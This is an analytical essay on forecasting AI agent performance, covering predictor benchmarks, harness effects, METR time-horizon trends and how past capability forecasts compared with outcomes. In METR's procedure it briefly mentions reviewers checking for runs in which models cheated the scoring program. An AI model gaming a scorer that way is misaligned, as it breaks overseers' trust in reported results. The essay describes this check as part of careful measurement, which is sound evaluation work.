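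Scores on these questions tracked the finished models' results on SWE-bench Verified much better than the general tests did. The team had no agent benchmark for web research, so they checked the web research questions against software repair too, which is weak support for using them to predict research agents. Very long questions made the match worse. Format requirements can also distort the scores. GLM-4.5 scored exactly zero at writing the next command in a repair, while a smaller model from the same family scored 27%. GLM-4.5 probably failed to produce the expected format rather than lacking the skill completely, but the zero still pulled its average below the smaller model's.

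Song, Sutawika and colleagues (2026), in *PACE*, chose individual questions from existing cheap tests to predict agent scores. They began with 19 benchmarks that need no tools and 14 finished models with known agent scores. For each of four agent benchmarks, their program picked the 100 questions whose results best predicted the agent score, then fitted a weighted sum of those results. To test the method, they left out one model at a time, repeated the selection without it and predicted its score.

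| Agent benchmark | Average error in points | Rank correlation | Pairs of models in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 5.8 | 0.79 | 83% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 2.1 | 0.67 | 79% |
| SWE-bench Multimodal | 2.2 | 0.89 | 85% |
| SWT-Bench (writing software tests) | 5.1 | 0.89 | 90% |

For the same accuracy, the 100 questions cost about a hundredth as much as running a random sample of the agent tasks. The errors are hard to interpret, however, because SWE-bench Verified has the smallest error but also the lowest rank correlation. Its ordinary correlation was 0.61, so the prediction explained only about 37% of the variance between models. The models' scores were probably close together, and guessing the average for every model might have given nearly as small an error.

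Of the 100 questions chosen to predict scores on SWE-bench Verified, which consists entirely of text, 65 tested visual understanding. Song and colleagues explain that such questions separate the current frontier models most sharply, whereas most of those models already do well on simple programming. This choice may be statistically sound for the 14 models studied, but it could fail for a new model whose developer concentrated on code and neglected images. The team advises refreshing the set of models regularly. All its agent scores came from one harness, OpenHands, so the experiment doesn't show whether the same questions would predict scores in another.

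PACE and APTBench both need a model that someone can already test. They can avoid the need for an expensive agent run or give a warning weeks or months before release, but a forecast two years out still requires a trend over time or compute.

### Starting before a model is finished

The earliest warning would come from the pretrained model. *APTBench* assumed that a pretrained model couldn't carry out a whole agent task because it hasn't learned to follow instructions. A year later, several of the same researchers got pretrained models to do so using a method called ASAP, which presents the task as a document for the model to continue (Qin, Huang and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training*).

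The document begins with the first three steps of another model's attempt, which show how commands and results should look. The pretrained model then takes over in the usual loop. If it tries to submit without editing anything, or repeats the same command, the harness gives it one hint.

Six open models each made eight attempts at the software repairs. In SWE-agent, one of the two harnesses, the success rate ranged from 7% for Gemma 4 26B to 38% for MiMo-V2.5. The method also detected changes during training that conventional tests missed. In the team's own 30-billion-parameter model, the success rate rose from 10% to 27% during the stage that introduced records of agents at work and longer contexts. Over the last third of that stage, it rose by 4.35 points, while the conventional tests' average rose by 0.09.

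As a predictor of the finished system, ASAP has had only a small test. The team gave four pretrained models the same light training on 70,000 examples, and their order stayed the same. But developers' full training can change the distances between models enormously:

| Model | Pretrained, with ASAP | Finished, in SWE-agent | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 34.2% | 49.4% | 1.9 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 37.7% | 74.0% | 4.7 |

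The two were three and a half points apart before further training and nearly 25 points apart afterwards. The two stages ran the model in different ways, so the comparison doesn't cleanly measure what training added, and Qin and colleagues present it only as a description. Even so, nobody could have forecast the scores after training from the scores before it.

Elicitation is a problem here as well, because the success rate depends on how the task is presented. On a sample of 100 repairs, Qwen3.5-35B succeeded in 24% of attempts when given no opening steps and 33% when given three. The researchers stopped at three because longer openings began to reveal parts of the solution. Writing the document entirely in JSON, a strict data format, cut the model's success rate to 4%.

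### What a compute budget can reach

In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) returned to training compute as the predictor, but estimated the score developers can attain with a given amount of it after good further training, rather than the average score. They drew the S-curve so that 98% of models fall below it, which keeps a few outliers from determining its height. They used about 5,000 existing results and 2,400 models that they tested themselves, on the same six benchmarks that Pimpale and colleagues used for backtesting.

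A model pretrained with 10<sup>24</sup> operations, about three times GPT-3's training compute, should be able to reach 83% on a test of following instructions and 54% on hard competition mathematics. To test how long such estimates hold, Zhang and colleagues fitted the curve to models from one period and checked it against models from the next. On four of the six benchmarks, the share of new models below the curve stayed within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. This share measures how many models scored above the curve but not by how much, so it isn't comparable with the errors in scores from the other methods.

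Mathematics was an exception. The score attainable with a given amount of compute kept rising because developers found better ways to train for it. The team estimates that the attainable mathematics score for a model with 13 billion parameters rose from 3% at the start of the data to 94% at the end, compared with a rise from 15% to 52% on a harder version of MMLU. A forecaster who estimated the relation between compute and mathematics scores early on and then held it constant would have missed almost all of the improvement.

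None of the six benchmarks involves tools, and agent skills have probably behaved more like mathematics than like knowledge, given how much developers now train for them. The checks also stayed within the range of compute that the fitted models covered, so they test whether a curve holds from one period to the next but not whether it extends to larger models. Forecasting the attainable score still applies to agents as a more careful version of the high-elicitation forecast, but it would require enough systems at each level of capability to find the 98% line.

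The study is also relevant to ASAP. Models pretrained with more compute quite often scored lower than models pretrained with less, but the score a model could reach after further training rose steadily with compute. On these benchmarks, compute therefore predicted that attainable score better than the model's score before further training did.

### Rankings, scores and thresholds

All of these predictions depend on the harness. Ndzomga (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, measured how much less accurate they become with a new harness, using published results for eight agent benchmarks, 33 harnesses and more than 70 model configurations. Ndzomga aimed to save money by running each system on some of a benchmark's tasks and predicting its full score. The table shows how accurate these predictions were with the best way of choosing tasks for each benchmark. R² is 1 for perfect predictions,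 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average score, and negative for worse ones.

| Systems held back for the test | Rank correlation | R² |
|---|---|---|
| One system at a time | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| All systems that use one harness | 0.92 | 0.65 |
| Systems submitted later | 0.90 | 0.71 |

With an unfamiliar harness, the predicted order of systems was nearly as accurate as before, with about 90% of pairs ordered correctly. The predicted scores were much less accurate. On one web-browsing benchmark, R² fell below zero while the rank correlation stayed above 0.90. A harness that raises or lowers every system's score makes all the predicted scores wrong without changing the order.

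However, a capability threshold is set as a score. Suppose three models score 35%, 45% and 55% in a familiar harness and the threshold is 60%. A new harness adds 0.7 to the log-odds of each, raising the scores to 52%, 62% and 71%. A forecaster who relied on the old scores would rank the models correctly but miss that two had crossed the threshold. In the invented forecast above, where log-odds rise by 1.2 a year, an error of 0.7 shifts the predicted crossing date by seven months.

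A ranking of models can help predict which ones pass a threshold once testers have run one of them in the new harness. If a model near the threshold passes, the models ranked above it would probably pass too. Testers can also use that one result to adjust the predicted scores of all the other models, which costs far less than testing every model again.

Ndzomga had results from each system in the new harness on some of the tasks, and predicted the rest. A forecaster usually has no results from the new harness and has to assume that models will keep the order they had in the old one, which the experiment doesn't test. ASAP gives a little direct evidence on this. The rankings of its six pretrained models in SWE-agent and OpenHands had a correlation of 0.89, though Qwen3.5-9B rose from 22% to 33% while Qwen3-30B fell from 7% to 4%.

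Hardy and colleagues estimated that rankings of complete systems were reliable on every benchmark, but that the reliability of rankings of the underlying models varied widely. This is compatible with Ndzomga's result, because Ndzomga ranked complete systems. Together, the two results suggest that it is usually safe to say one system beats another, but that predicting which model will do better in a future harness is safe on some benchmarks and close to a guess on others. A forecaster can check a benchmark by comparing how the same models rank in two existing harnesses. If the rankings disagree, a run with one model near the threshold is weak evidence about the other models.

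### Where to put the tool gain

If the S-curve comes from scores with tools, *a* and *b* already include the gain from tools, and adding it again would count it twice. The forecaster needs to add a gain only when the curve comes from scores without tools, or when the system being forecast will have different tools or a different harness from the systems behind the curve. The gain can be added in three places.

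| Where the gain goes | Log-odds with tools | What it assumes | Data needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offset | (*a* + *g*) + *b*C | The same odds ratio for every model | One model, with and without the tool |
| Slope | (*a* + *g*) + (*b* + *h*)C | The gain changes steadily with capability | Several models, with and without |
| Separate curves | *a*′ + *b*′C for each harness | Nothing shared between harnesses | Several models in each harness, not necessarily the same ones |

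Adding D points to the capability index C before applying the curve adds *b*D to the log-odds, which is equivalent to changing the offset. This is convenient when someone has published a tool's benefit in index points, but it implies a bigger gain on benchmarks with steeper curves, which may not be true of the tool.

With a straight line for each harness, the slope method and separate curves give the same forecast if the same models provide all the data. They differ when the data are uneven. If 15 models have scores in an old harness and three in a new one, a separate curve for the new harness is fitted to only three points, and one lucky run can tilt it badly. Keeping the old slope and estimating only a new offset is safer in that case. Separate curves are better when different groups of models were tested in each harness, as with Pimpale's low- and high-elicitation forecasts.

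Ruan and colleagues' work on chain of thought shows how much the choice can matter. The technique isn't a tool, but the procedure is the same. They fitted one curve to pretrained models' scores on school mathematics without the technique and another to scores with it. They expressed capability as the compute that a model from the Llama 2 family would need to do equally well. With *x* as the base-10 logarithm of that compute, in units of 10<sup>21</sup> operations, their curves were:

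log-odds without = 1.09*x* − 4.77

log-odds with = 2.04*x* − 5.53

| Equivalent compute | Without | With | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>22</sup> | 2% | 3% | 1.2 |
| 10<sup>23</sup> | 7% | 19% | 3.1 |
| 10<sup>24</sup> | 18% | 64% | 8.1 |

A forecaster who measured the gain at 10<sup>23</sup> and attributed it entirely to the offset would have predicted 41% for models at 10<sup>24</sup>, where the fitted curve gives 64%. Ruan and colleagues fitted both curves to weaker models, roughly up to the smallest Llama 2, and the curves predicted stronger ones well, so the change in slope was visible before the stronger models' scores were available. They also tested taking the most common answer from five attempts. This barely changed the slope (from 1.97 to 2.19), so an offset would have been nearly enough for that technique.

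For most tools nobody has this many pairs of scores, so most forecasters will start with an offset. In the invented forecast, suppose the same models without tools follow log-odds = 0.08 × (C − 160). At today's capability of 140, the tool gain is 1.1 in log-odds. Adding that same gain to the forecast without tools gives 72% in 18 months, whereas the curve fitted to scores with tools gave 79%. The 7-point difference arises entirely because the curve with tools has a slope of 0.10 instead of 0.08, and with noisy scores from ten models a forecaster could easily mistake one slope for the other.

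## Extending the trend of tool-equipped systems directly

A forecaster can test each new model with its tools attached and extend the trend in those scores, without estimating the gain from tools separately. If the testers adopt better tools and harnesses, the trend includes those improvements as well as improvements in the models. The best-known series of this kind is METR's *time horizon*, the length of task that a system completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

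### How METR computes a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure, which runs roughly as follows.

1. METR collects tasks that a program can score. The suite it introduced in January 2026 has 228, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.
2. Skilled people attempt each task against the clock, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so successes in one hour and four hours give a human time of two hours.
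3. METR tries the new model on a small development set, chooses a harness and fixes faults that have nothing to do with ability.
4. The model attempts each task in a separate test set six times, within limits on tokens and time. Reviewers look for runs that cheated the scoring program.
5. METR fits a curve that predicts success from human time, and finds the time at which the curve passes through 50%.
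6. It plots the logarithm of each model's horizon against release date and fits a straight line. The slope gives the doubling time.

The curve in the fifth step is

log-odds of success = α − β log<sub>2</sub>(*t*)

where *t* is the human time, α is higher for better models and β is how fast success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that *t* is in minutes, α is 4.2 and β is 0.6. The log-odds are zero when log<sub>2</sub>(*t*) is 7, so the 50% horizon is 2<sup>7</sup>, or 128 minutes. Success of 80% requires log-odds of 1.39, which puts the 80% horizon at 26 minutes.

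Both horizons depend on the same two numbers, so the 80% horizon is a poor independent check on the 50% horizon. In a research note, METR (2026) explains that a model can improve on very long tasks and end up with a lower 80% horizon, because the curve has to flatten to fit the new successes.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take a person, and the system usually finishes them several times faster. The 50% success rate at that length is an average across tasks, and the rate on individual tasks can be much higher or lower. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

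METR's account of its testing also indicates how much of each model's ability the series captures. METR picks the harness for each model from several candidates, including Claude Code and Codex, and checks afterwards whether the model had enough tokens. These steps guard against scores far below a model's ability, and when METR tested those two products directly, it found no clear benefit over its own harnesses. But a week or two of work with a small development set is far less effort than developers put into a system for one benchmark. The line is best read as what a competent tester gets from a public model with ordinary tools, and a specialised team may do better.

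### The November 2026 trend

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that METR's time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025. That increase over 20 months is a doubling every 4.2 months, slightly slower than the reported rate, though the tasks changed in between.

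METR needed the new tasks because its older suite had become too easy. It had warned since May that the suite couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Only 31 of the 228 tasks took people eight hours or longer, according to METR (2026), and a model's measured horizon depends mostly on tasks close to the length at which it fails half the time. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* gives the example of Claude Opus 4.6, which succeeded 98% of the time on the 82 tasks of up to four minutes and 94% of the time on tasks of 16 minutes to about an hour. Those results are almost no help in determining whether its horizon was 10 hours or 30. A METR researcher replied that the model's real horizon was beyond what the suite could measure.

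The update also included work that requires judgement, where models did worse. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. But nobody can calculate a doubling time from two such ratings, so a forecaster shouldn't apply the 3.6-month figure to work that requires judgement.

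### A forecast one year ahead

If the horizon today is *H* and it doubles every *d* months, the horizon in *k* months will be *H* × 2<sup>*k*/*d*</sup>. The table below starts from 27 hours in November 2026 and compares the current doubling time with seven months, METR's original estimate for models released since 2019. The lengths of a working week, month and year come from *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a software economics paper that extends METR's trend in the same way.

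| | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in one year | 10 times | 3.3 times |
| Horizon in November 2027 | 272 hours | 89 hours |
| Time until 40 hours (a working week) | 2 months | 4 months |
| Time until 167 hours (a working month) | 9 months | 18 months |
| Time until 2,000 hours (a working year) | 22 months | 43 months |

The two forecasts differ by a factor of three after one year and more than nine after two. The slower rate is worth including because the recent speed may have a temporary cause. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay from early 2026, attributes much of the faster growth to developers rapidly expanding reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for successful attempts. Once that training takes up a large share of their computing budget, developers can no longer expand it as quickly, and growth may return to the older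 rate. The November figure does not yet show such a slowdown.

If today's horizon were actually 13.5 hours instead of 27, every date in the left column would be 3.6 months later and every date in the right column seven months later, however far ahead it is. An error in the doubling time would shift distant dates more than near ones.

### Statistical criticism

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested how much these figures depend on the human times, which METR's calculation treats as exact. The check allowed for the small number of people who attempted each task, for failed attempts and for tasks that no person completed. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. Changing a 3.6-month doubling time by 10% in either direction would put the November 2027 forecast between about 220 and 350 hours.

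The horizons were much less stable than the doubling times. Counting the failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between two people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so if the measured horizon is 27 hours, the true one could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. Such errors don't change the doubling times, because multiplying every human time by the same factor shifts the whole trend line up or down without changing its slope.

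An error that grows with task length would change the slope. ErnestScribbler couldn't rule out that METR gave harder tasks to stronger people, whose times would understate how long an ordinary professional needs. If, hypothetically, a tenfold increase in recorded time were really a 13-fold increase, the true doubling time would be about 3.2 months instead of 3.6.

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) questions the assumption in METR's formula that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for an AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated the relationship from METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes but rises fairly steadily elsewhere. Their model also predicted results on held-out tasks better than a version that kept METR's assumption, by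 every measure they used.

So equal multiples of the time horizon don't always mean equal progress. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. In the faster column of the table, the horizon grows tenfold again, from 27 hours to 272, and nobody knows how difficulty rises over that range. If difficulty barely rises, a modest improvement in models would extend the horizon quickly, but if it rises steeply, the horizon could stall even while models improved as fast as before.

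Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth. They also estimated each system's ability without converting it into hours, and the rescaled estimates almost matched METR's published horizons. This supports the trend more than it supports the use of hours as the unit. For a long forecast, it makes sense to extend the trend in ability and convert the result to hours only at the end, treating that conversion as uncertain.

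They also found that repeated runs add less information than the same number of independent runs would. If runs were independent, a system's runs on a task would all succeed or all fail about 60% of the time. The actual figure was 83%. Adding tasks would therefore improve the estimates much more than repeating the same ones.

Choices in the analysis matter most for the newest models, because few tasks are long enough to measure them. In March 2026 METR (2026) corrected a mistake that had inflated recent models' horizons. Some of those horizons fell by up to 20%, while older models' horizons changed less. At the current rate, a 20% error amounts to a little over a month of progress. Uncertainty about the shape of the trend is a bigger problem. METR found that an exponential fitted its data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. But *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish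 between trajectories* found that four curves fitted the later data about equally well and gave very different forecasts. Error bands rarely include this uncertainty. Those in *The Customer Is the Builder*, for example, account for which models were in the sample, but not for the choice of curve or tasks.

METR has found similar exponential trends in other fields, though at very different time horizons. A critic in Transformer replied that those benchmarks offer little independent support for the trend, because annotators guessed many of the human times and developers train their models for all of the tests. This seems a fair objection to generalising the trend across fields, but a weaker one to forecasting performance on self-contained programming tasks, since developers will presumably keep training for those.

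### Trends from paid work

The Remote Labor Index measures how often evaluators judge an AI agent's work on real freelance projects to be at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at its launch.

Extending that line by another year gives a forecast that depends heavily on one release. In log-odds, the score rose from −3.66 to −0.35 in 13 months. At the same pace it would reach about 94% in November 2027, whereas adding the same number of percentage points per month would give 77%. Anthropic's table also lists about 21% for Claude Opus 5.5 and for GPT-6 Astra. With 21% as the latest score, the log-odds calculation would have given about 70%. The series is good evidence of rapid progress, but it has too few points to predict the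 score a year ahead reliably.

AI systems can also complete a high share of projects acceptably and still fall short of an employer's standard. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes the same argument against time horizons by comparing them with figures from OpenAI and Google on how well AI performs on work inside those companies. Converting Epoch AI's capability index into a time horizon gave 26.7 hours at 80% success for the best models on 1 September. That was 133 times OpenAI's central estimate for its internal work, which implies an internal horizon of about 12 minutes.

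Much of that gap probably comes from the conversion. METR's figure of up to 27 hours, published in November, is for 50% success, and 80% horizons are far shorter. In February, METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 14.5 hours for 50% and one hour for 80%. If the same ratio held for the newest models, their 80% horizon would be about two hours, or ten times OpenAI's internal figure. An 80% horizon is also very sensitive to impossible requests, because no system can reach 80% on short requests if more than a fifth of them are impossible. Even so, a tenfold gap is large, and a forecast of office work should start from data on office work where they exist.

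### Choosing between the two routes

A direct forecast assumes that tools and harnesses will keep improving at about the pace they did during the series. A new kind of tool, or a switch to a much better harness, breaks that assumption. Suppose four models released six months apart have horizons of 1, 2, 4 and 8 hours. A fifth would reach 16 hours in the same harness, but the testers adopt a better one and measure 32. A line fitted to all five points has a doubling time of five months instead of six. Starting from the latest model's 32 hours, a year of growth at that rate gives 169 hours, whereas the true six-month doubling time gives 128.

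The forecaster can correct for a change of harness by running an older model in the new one. If the fourth model's horizon rises from 8 hours to 16, the new harness doubles the horizon, and the forecaster can double the earlier points before fitting the line. METR made a similar comparison when it changed its tasks and testing software in January 2026, and found that most of the change in horizons came from the new tasks and random variation, and only a small share from the new software.

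Forecasting from the underlying model depends on a stable link between general capability and performance with tools, and training can change that link. When Epoch AI studied whether AI progress had sped up, it found acceleration on three measures, mostly of programming and mathematics, but none on WeirdML V2, a test that gives models no external tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers had not focused their recent reinforcement learning on that setup. However, Epoch AI had only about a year of earlier data for the test, so it could have missed an acceleration. If the difference is real, a forecaster who measured capability with a test like WeirdML would have underestimated systems with tools.

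| Situation | Better starting point |
|---|---|
| Several recent systems have scores on the same tasks, and the forecast is for the next year or so | The direct trend |
| Developers are changing how they train models to use tools | The direct trend |
| Few systems have attempted the tasks | The underlying model |
| The forecast is for a harness or set of tools that nobody has tested yet | The underlying model, with an estimated gain |
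| Scores on the agent tasks are close to the maximum | The underlying model, or harder tasks |

Making both forecasts is worthwhile when data allow. The invented capability index from the earlier example rises by 12 points a year, and in Epoch AI's rough relation, 5 points correspond to one doubling of the time horizon. Together these imply 2.4 doublings in a year, which would take the horizon from 27 hours to about 143 hours, while the direct trend gives 272 hours.

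Running an older model in today's harness helps find the cause of such a gap. If the model does much better than it did in its original harness, harness progress is driving part of the direct trend, and the forecaster has to judge whether that progress will continue. If the model gains little, the relation between the index and the horizon has probably changed, so the forecaster should refit it using only recent models. A forecaster who can't run this test should give the whole range, 143 to 272 hours, and lean towards the direct figure for the next few months, because it relies on one fewer assumption. Close agreement between the two forecasts should raise confidence only modestly, since both are fitted to largely the same models, and the same change in how developers train models would make both wrong.

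## How past forecasts compare with what happened

Few forecasts of tool-equipped systems give both a number and a date, and most of those that have come due concern 2025. In early 2025, Pimpale and colleagues predicted benchmark scores for January 2026. They used a model's release date to predict a general rating, then used that rating to predict its score on each benchmark. Around the same time, AI Digest asked 421 people, mostly early in their AI careers, to predict the best scores at the end of the year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their answers with the results. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in April 2025, predicted a software-repair score for the middle of that year. The AI Futures Project graded its own prediction in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026).

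In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 and 2025 so far* (2025) gave an expected doubling time of about 170 days for METR's time horizon. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, predicted that the horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. She raised that figure in March, as she explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026).

In the table, a positive error means AI systems did better than the forecast. For time horizons, the error is the outcome divided by the forecast.

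| Forecast | Due | Predicted | Outcome | Error | Error in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pimpale and colleagues, SWE-bench Verified, high elicitation | January 2026 | 87% | 80.9% | −6 points | −0.46 |
| The same, low elicitation | January 2026 | 54% | No matching run | Unknown | Unknown |
| Pimpale and colleagues, Cybench, high elicitation | January 2026 | 66% | 82% | +16 points | +0.85 |
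| The same, low elicitation | January 2026 | 55% | No matching run | Unknown | Unknown |
| Pimpale and colleagues, RE-Bench | January 2026 | 0.73 | 1.13 | +0.40 | +0.99 |
| Survey median, SWE-bench Verified | End of 2025 | 88% | 80.9% | −7 points | −0.55 |
| Survey median, Cybench | End of 2025 | 62% | 82% | +20 points | +1.03 |
| Survey median, RE-Bench | End of 2025 | 1.1 | 1.13 | +0.03 | +0.08 |
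| Survey median, OSWorld (computer use) | End of 2025 | 60% | 72.6% | +13 points | +0.57 |
| Survey median, FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | End of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% | +1 point | +0.03 |
| *AI 2027*, SWE-bench Verified | Mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% | −10.5 points | −0.66 |
| 170-day doubling, from GPT-5 | November 2026 | 16 hours | Up to 27 hours | 1.7 times | |
| Cotra, January forecast | End of 2026 | 24 hours | Up to 27 hours in November | 1.1 times so far | |
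| Cotra, March revision | End of 2026 | Over 100 hours | Up to 27 hours in November | About a quarter so far | |
| Aschenbrenner, an agent like a remote worker | 2027 | No score given | Not yet due | | |

The outcomes for January 2026 are the best scores known at the end of December 2025. RE-Bench scores can exceed 1, so the log-odds are calculated with a maximum of 1.67, the value Pimpale and colleagues used.

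### Benchmark scores

All three forecasts for SWE-bench Verified were too high. *AI 2027* predicted that scores would rise from 72% to 85% within a few months, but the best score was only 74.5% by the summer and still below 85% at the end of the year. Survey respondents who expected fast progress pointed out that developers tune their models for this benchmark and that scores often climb quickly in the middle of an S-curve. Epoch AI accepted these arguments and was puzzled that scores stopped near 81%.

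Faulty questions are a poor explanation for scores near 81%. Epoch AI cites estimates that 5% to 10% of the benchmark's questions have errors, and at least one model had solved 87% of all the questions across Epoch's own runs. Claude Mythos 5 later scored 95.5%, so the errors did not limit scores to about 81%. Its result also means that systems passed 90% during 2026, within the interval of October 2025 to September 2027 that Pimpale and colleagues gave for reaching 90%.

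A general slowdown in the models probably wasn't the problem either, because it should have shown up on Cybench, OSWorld and SWE-bench Verified alike. Between the survey's starting scores and the end of 2025, the log-odds of success rose by about 2.1 on both Cybench and OSWorld, but by only 0.5 on SWE-bench Verified, counting from the 71.7% that OpenAI had announced for its o3 model.

The two high-elicitation forecasts depend on the same line from release date to Elo rating, so an error in its slope would have pushed both forecasts in the same direction. The forecast for SWE-bench Verified was too high and the one for Cybench was too low, so at least one of the errors must come from the step that converts a rating into a benchmark score. For SWE-bench Verified, the most likely cause is the forecast's assumption that harnesses would keep improving at their earlier pace.

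On Cybench, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 32 of 39 tasks, about six more than the high-elicitation forecast implied. With so few tasks, the score has a standard error of about 6 percentage points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the 16-point miss. Later work on elicitation and the extra computation that reasoning models use while answering may each have raised the score. The published scores don't show how Opus 4.5 would have done with an early-2025 harness and token limit, so they can't be used to separate these two causes.

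The survey respondents' forecasts for Cybench, a hacking test, were wrong for another reason, which is that many expected developers to avoid publishing high scores that would invite scrutiny. Forecasting the best reported score involves predicting partly what companies will choose to test and publish.

The year-end RE-Bench score covers only five of the seven tasks, but the two missing tasks can't explain why the forecast was too low. Even if the model had scored zero on both, the same as the unimproved starting code, its average would have been 0.81, above the forecast of 0.73. Without those tasks, it is unclear whether AI systems had passed the human experts' baseline of 1, which was forecast for around December 2026. The year-end score came from Gemini 3 Pro, and Epoch AI thinks Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have done better.

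The median survey forecast for RE-Bench was almost exactly right, although respondents started from a best score of about 0.6. Respondents with the highest forecasts expected the new reasoning models to do well on this kind of task. Pimpale and colleagues had fitted their curve almost entirely to older models, so their forecast probably missed because developers changed how they train models and how much computation those models use on each task. Some of the error may also come from the harness, because METR had put little effort into elicitation for the runs used to fit the curve.

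A benchmark can change after a forecast is made. OSWorld's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July 2025, and a tenth of the tasks depend on live web pages. Epoch AI first recorded the year-end score as 66.3% and later revised it to 72.6%, which raised the error in the median forecast from 6 percentage points to 13.

We cannot use these figures to test either low-elicitation forecast, because the forecasts were for a plain harness and the year-end scores come from whichever system did best. The 27-point gap between the forecast of 54% and the best score of 80.9% therefore includes whatever the better harnesses added. However, mini-SWE-agent is even simpler than that plain harness and its scores were competitive, which suggests that 54% was too low. Pimpale and colleagues published their code, so someone could check by running it on a model from late 2025.

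### Time horizons

When Cotra made the January forecast, the longest measured horizon was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours by the end of 2026. Cotra raised this to 24 hours because growth might have sped up. The forecast's 20th percentile was about 15 hours and its 80th was about 40.

Seven weeks later, Cotra considered the forecast much too low. METR had estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released only two and a half months after its predecessor, at about 12 hours. (METR's March correction probably explains why this is lower than the original 14.5 hours.) The 95% interval was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, so Cotra gave more weight to results on individual tasks. Of the 19 software tasks in METR's set that would take people longer than eight hours, Opus 4.6 had solved 14 at least once and four reliably. Cotra now guessed that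 the horizon would be over 100 hours by the end of the year.

The January forecast now looks more accurate than the revision. If the 27-hour horizon that Kinniment and colleagues reported in November keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will reach about 35 hours at the end of December. That is within the January forecast's range and about a third of the revised figure.

This verdict is less certain because the November figure comes from METR's new, harder tasks. A system that reaches 27 hours on them might have reached 15 or 60 on an extended version of the old ones. The earlier figures were also uncertain for long tasks. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), people had been timed on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and the other times were estimates.

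Over the same period, the models improved slightly faster than Cotra expected. Cotra had also forecast that Epoch AI's capability index would rise from 154 to 169 during 2026. A steady rise would have put it at about 164 in September. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra that month, and it scored 166, according to Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. The record doesn't show how much the time horizon gained from better tools or larger token budgets, since METR chose a harness for each new model and didn't rerun Opus 4.5 on the new tasks under the old conditions.

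The August 2025 forecast was too low because it gave too little weight to the recent trend. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 and 2025 so far* estimated that the horizon had doubled every 135 days that year, but suggested the speedup might be a one-time jump from o3. Starting from GPT-5's 2 hours 17 minutes, doubling every 170 days gives about 16 hours in November 2026. By the spring, Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* put the doubling time for 2025 at about 3.5 months and described three releases in a row that beat expectations.

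These forecasters may have reacted too strongly to the latest release. The August forecast followed a summer in which GPT-5 reached a horizon of little more than two hours, when eight had seemed possible. Cotra's revision followed an unexpectedly strong model. The FrontierMath survey shows the same pattern. The median forecast was about 30% below the eventual score among people who answered before OpenAI announced o3, and about 10% above it among those who answered afterwards. A new model adds only one noisy point to a trend, so it is usually better to refit the whole trend than to start again from that model.

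### Forecasts that are hard to score

How accurate *AI 2027* looks depends heavily on the measure used. When its authors graded it in early 2026, progress on its quantitative predictions had been about 65% as fast as in the scenario. Time horizons at 80% success had grown at 66% of the pace in the published graph, but at 104% of the pace in a central run of the model behind the scenario. The two figures differ because the graph contained an error.

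By November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) thought AI was speeding up Anthropic's research by an amount that *AI 2027* had predicted for five months later. Their *Q3.5 Timelines Update* based this comparison on METR's estimate of the speedup. Naam compared the scenario with OpenAI's figures for work inside the company and found the scenario's 80% time horizon 111 times too long. Benchmark tasks differ so much from internal office work that this ratio is a poor measure of how well the scenario predicted benchmarks.

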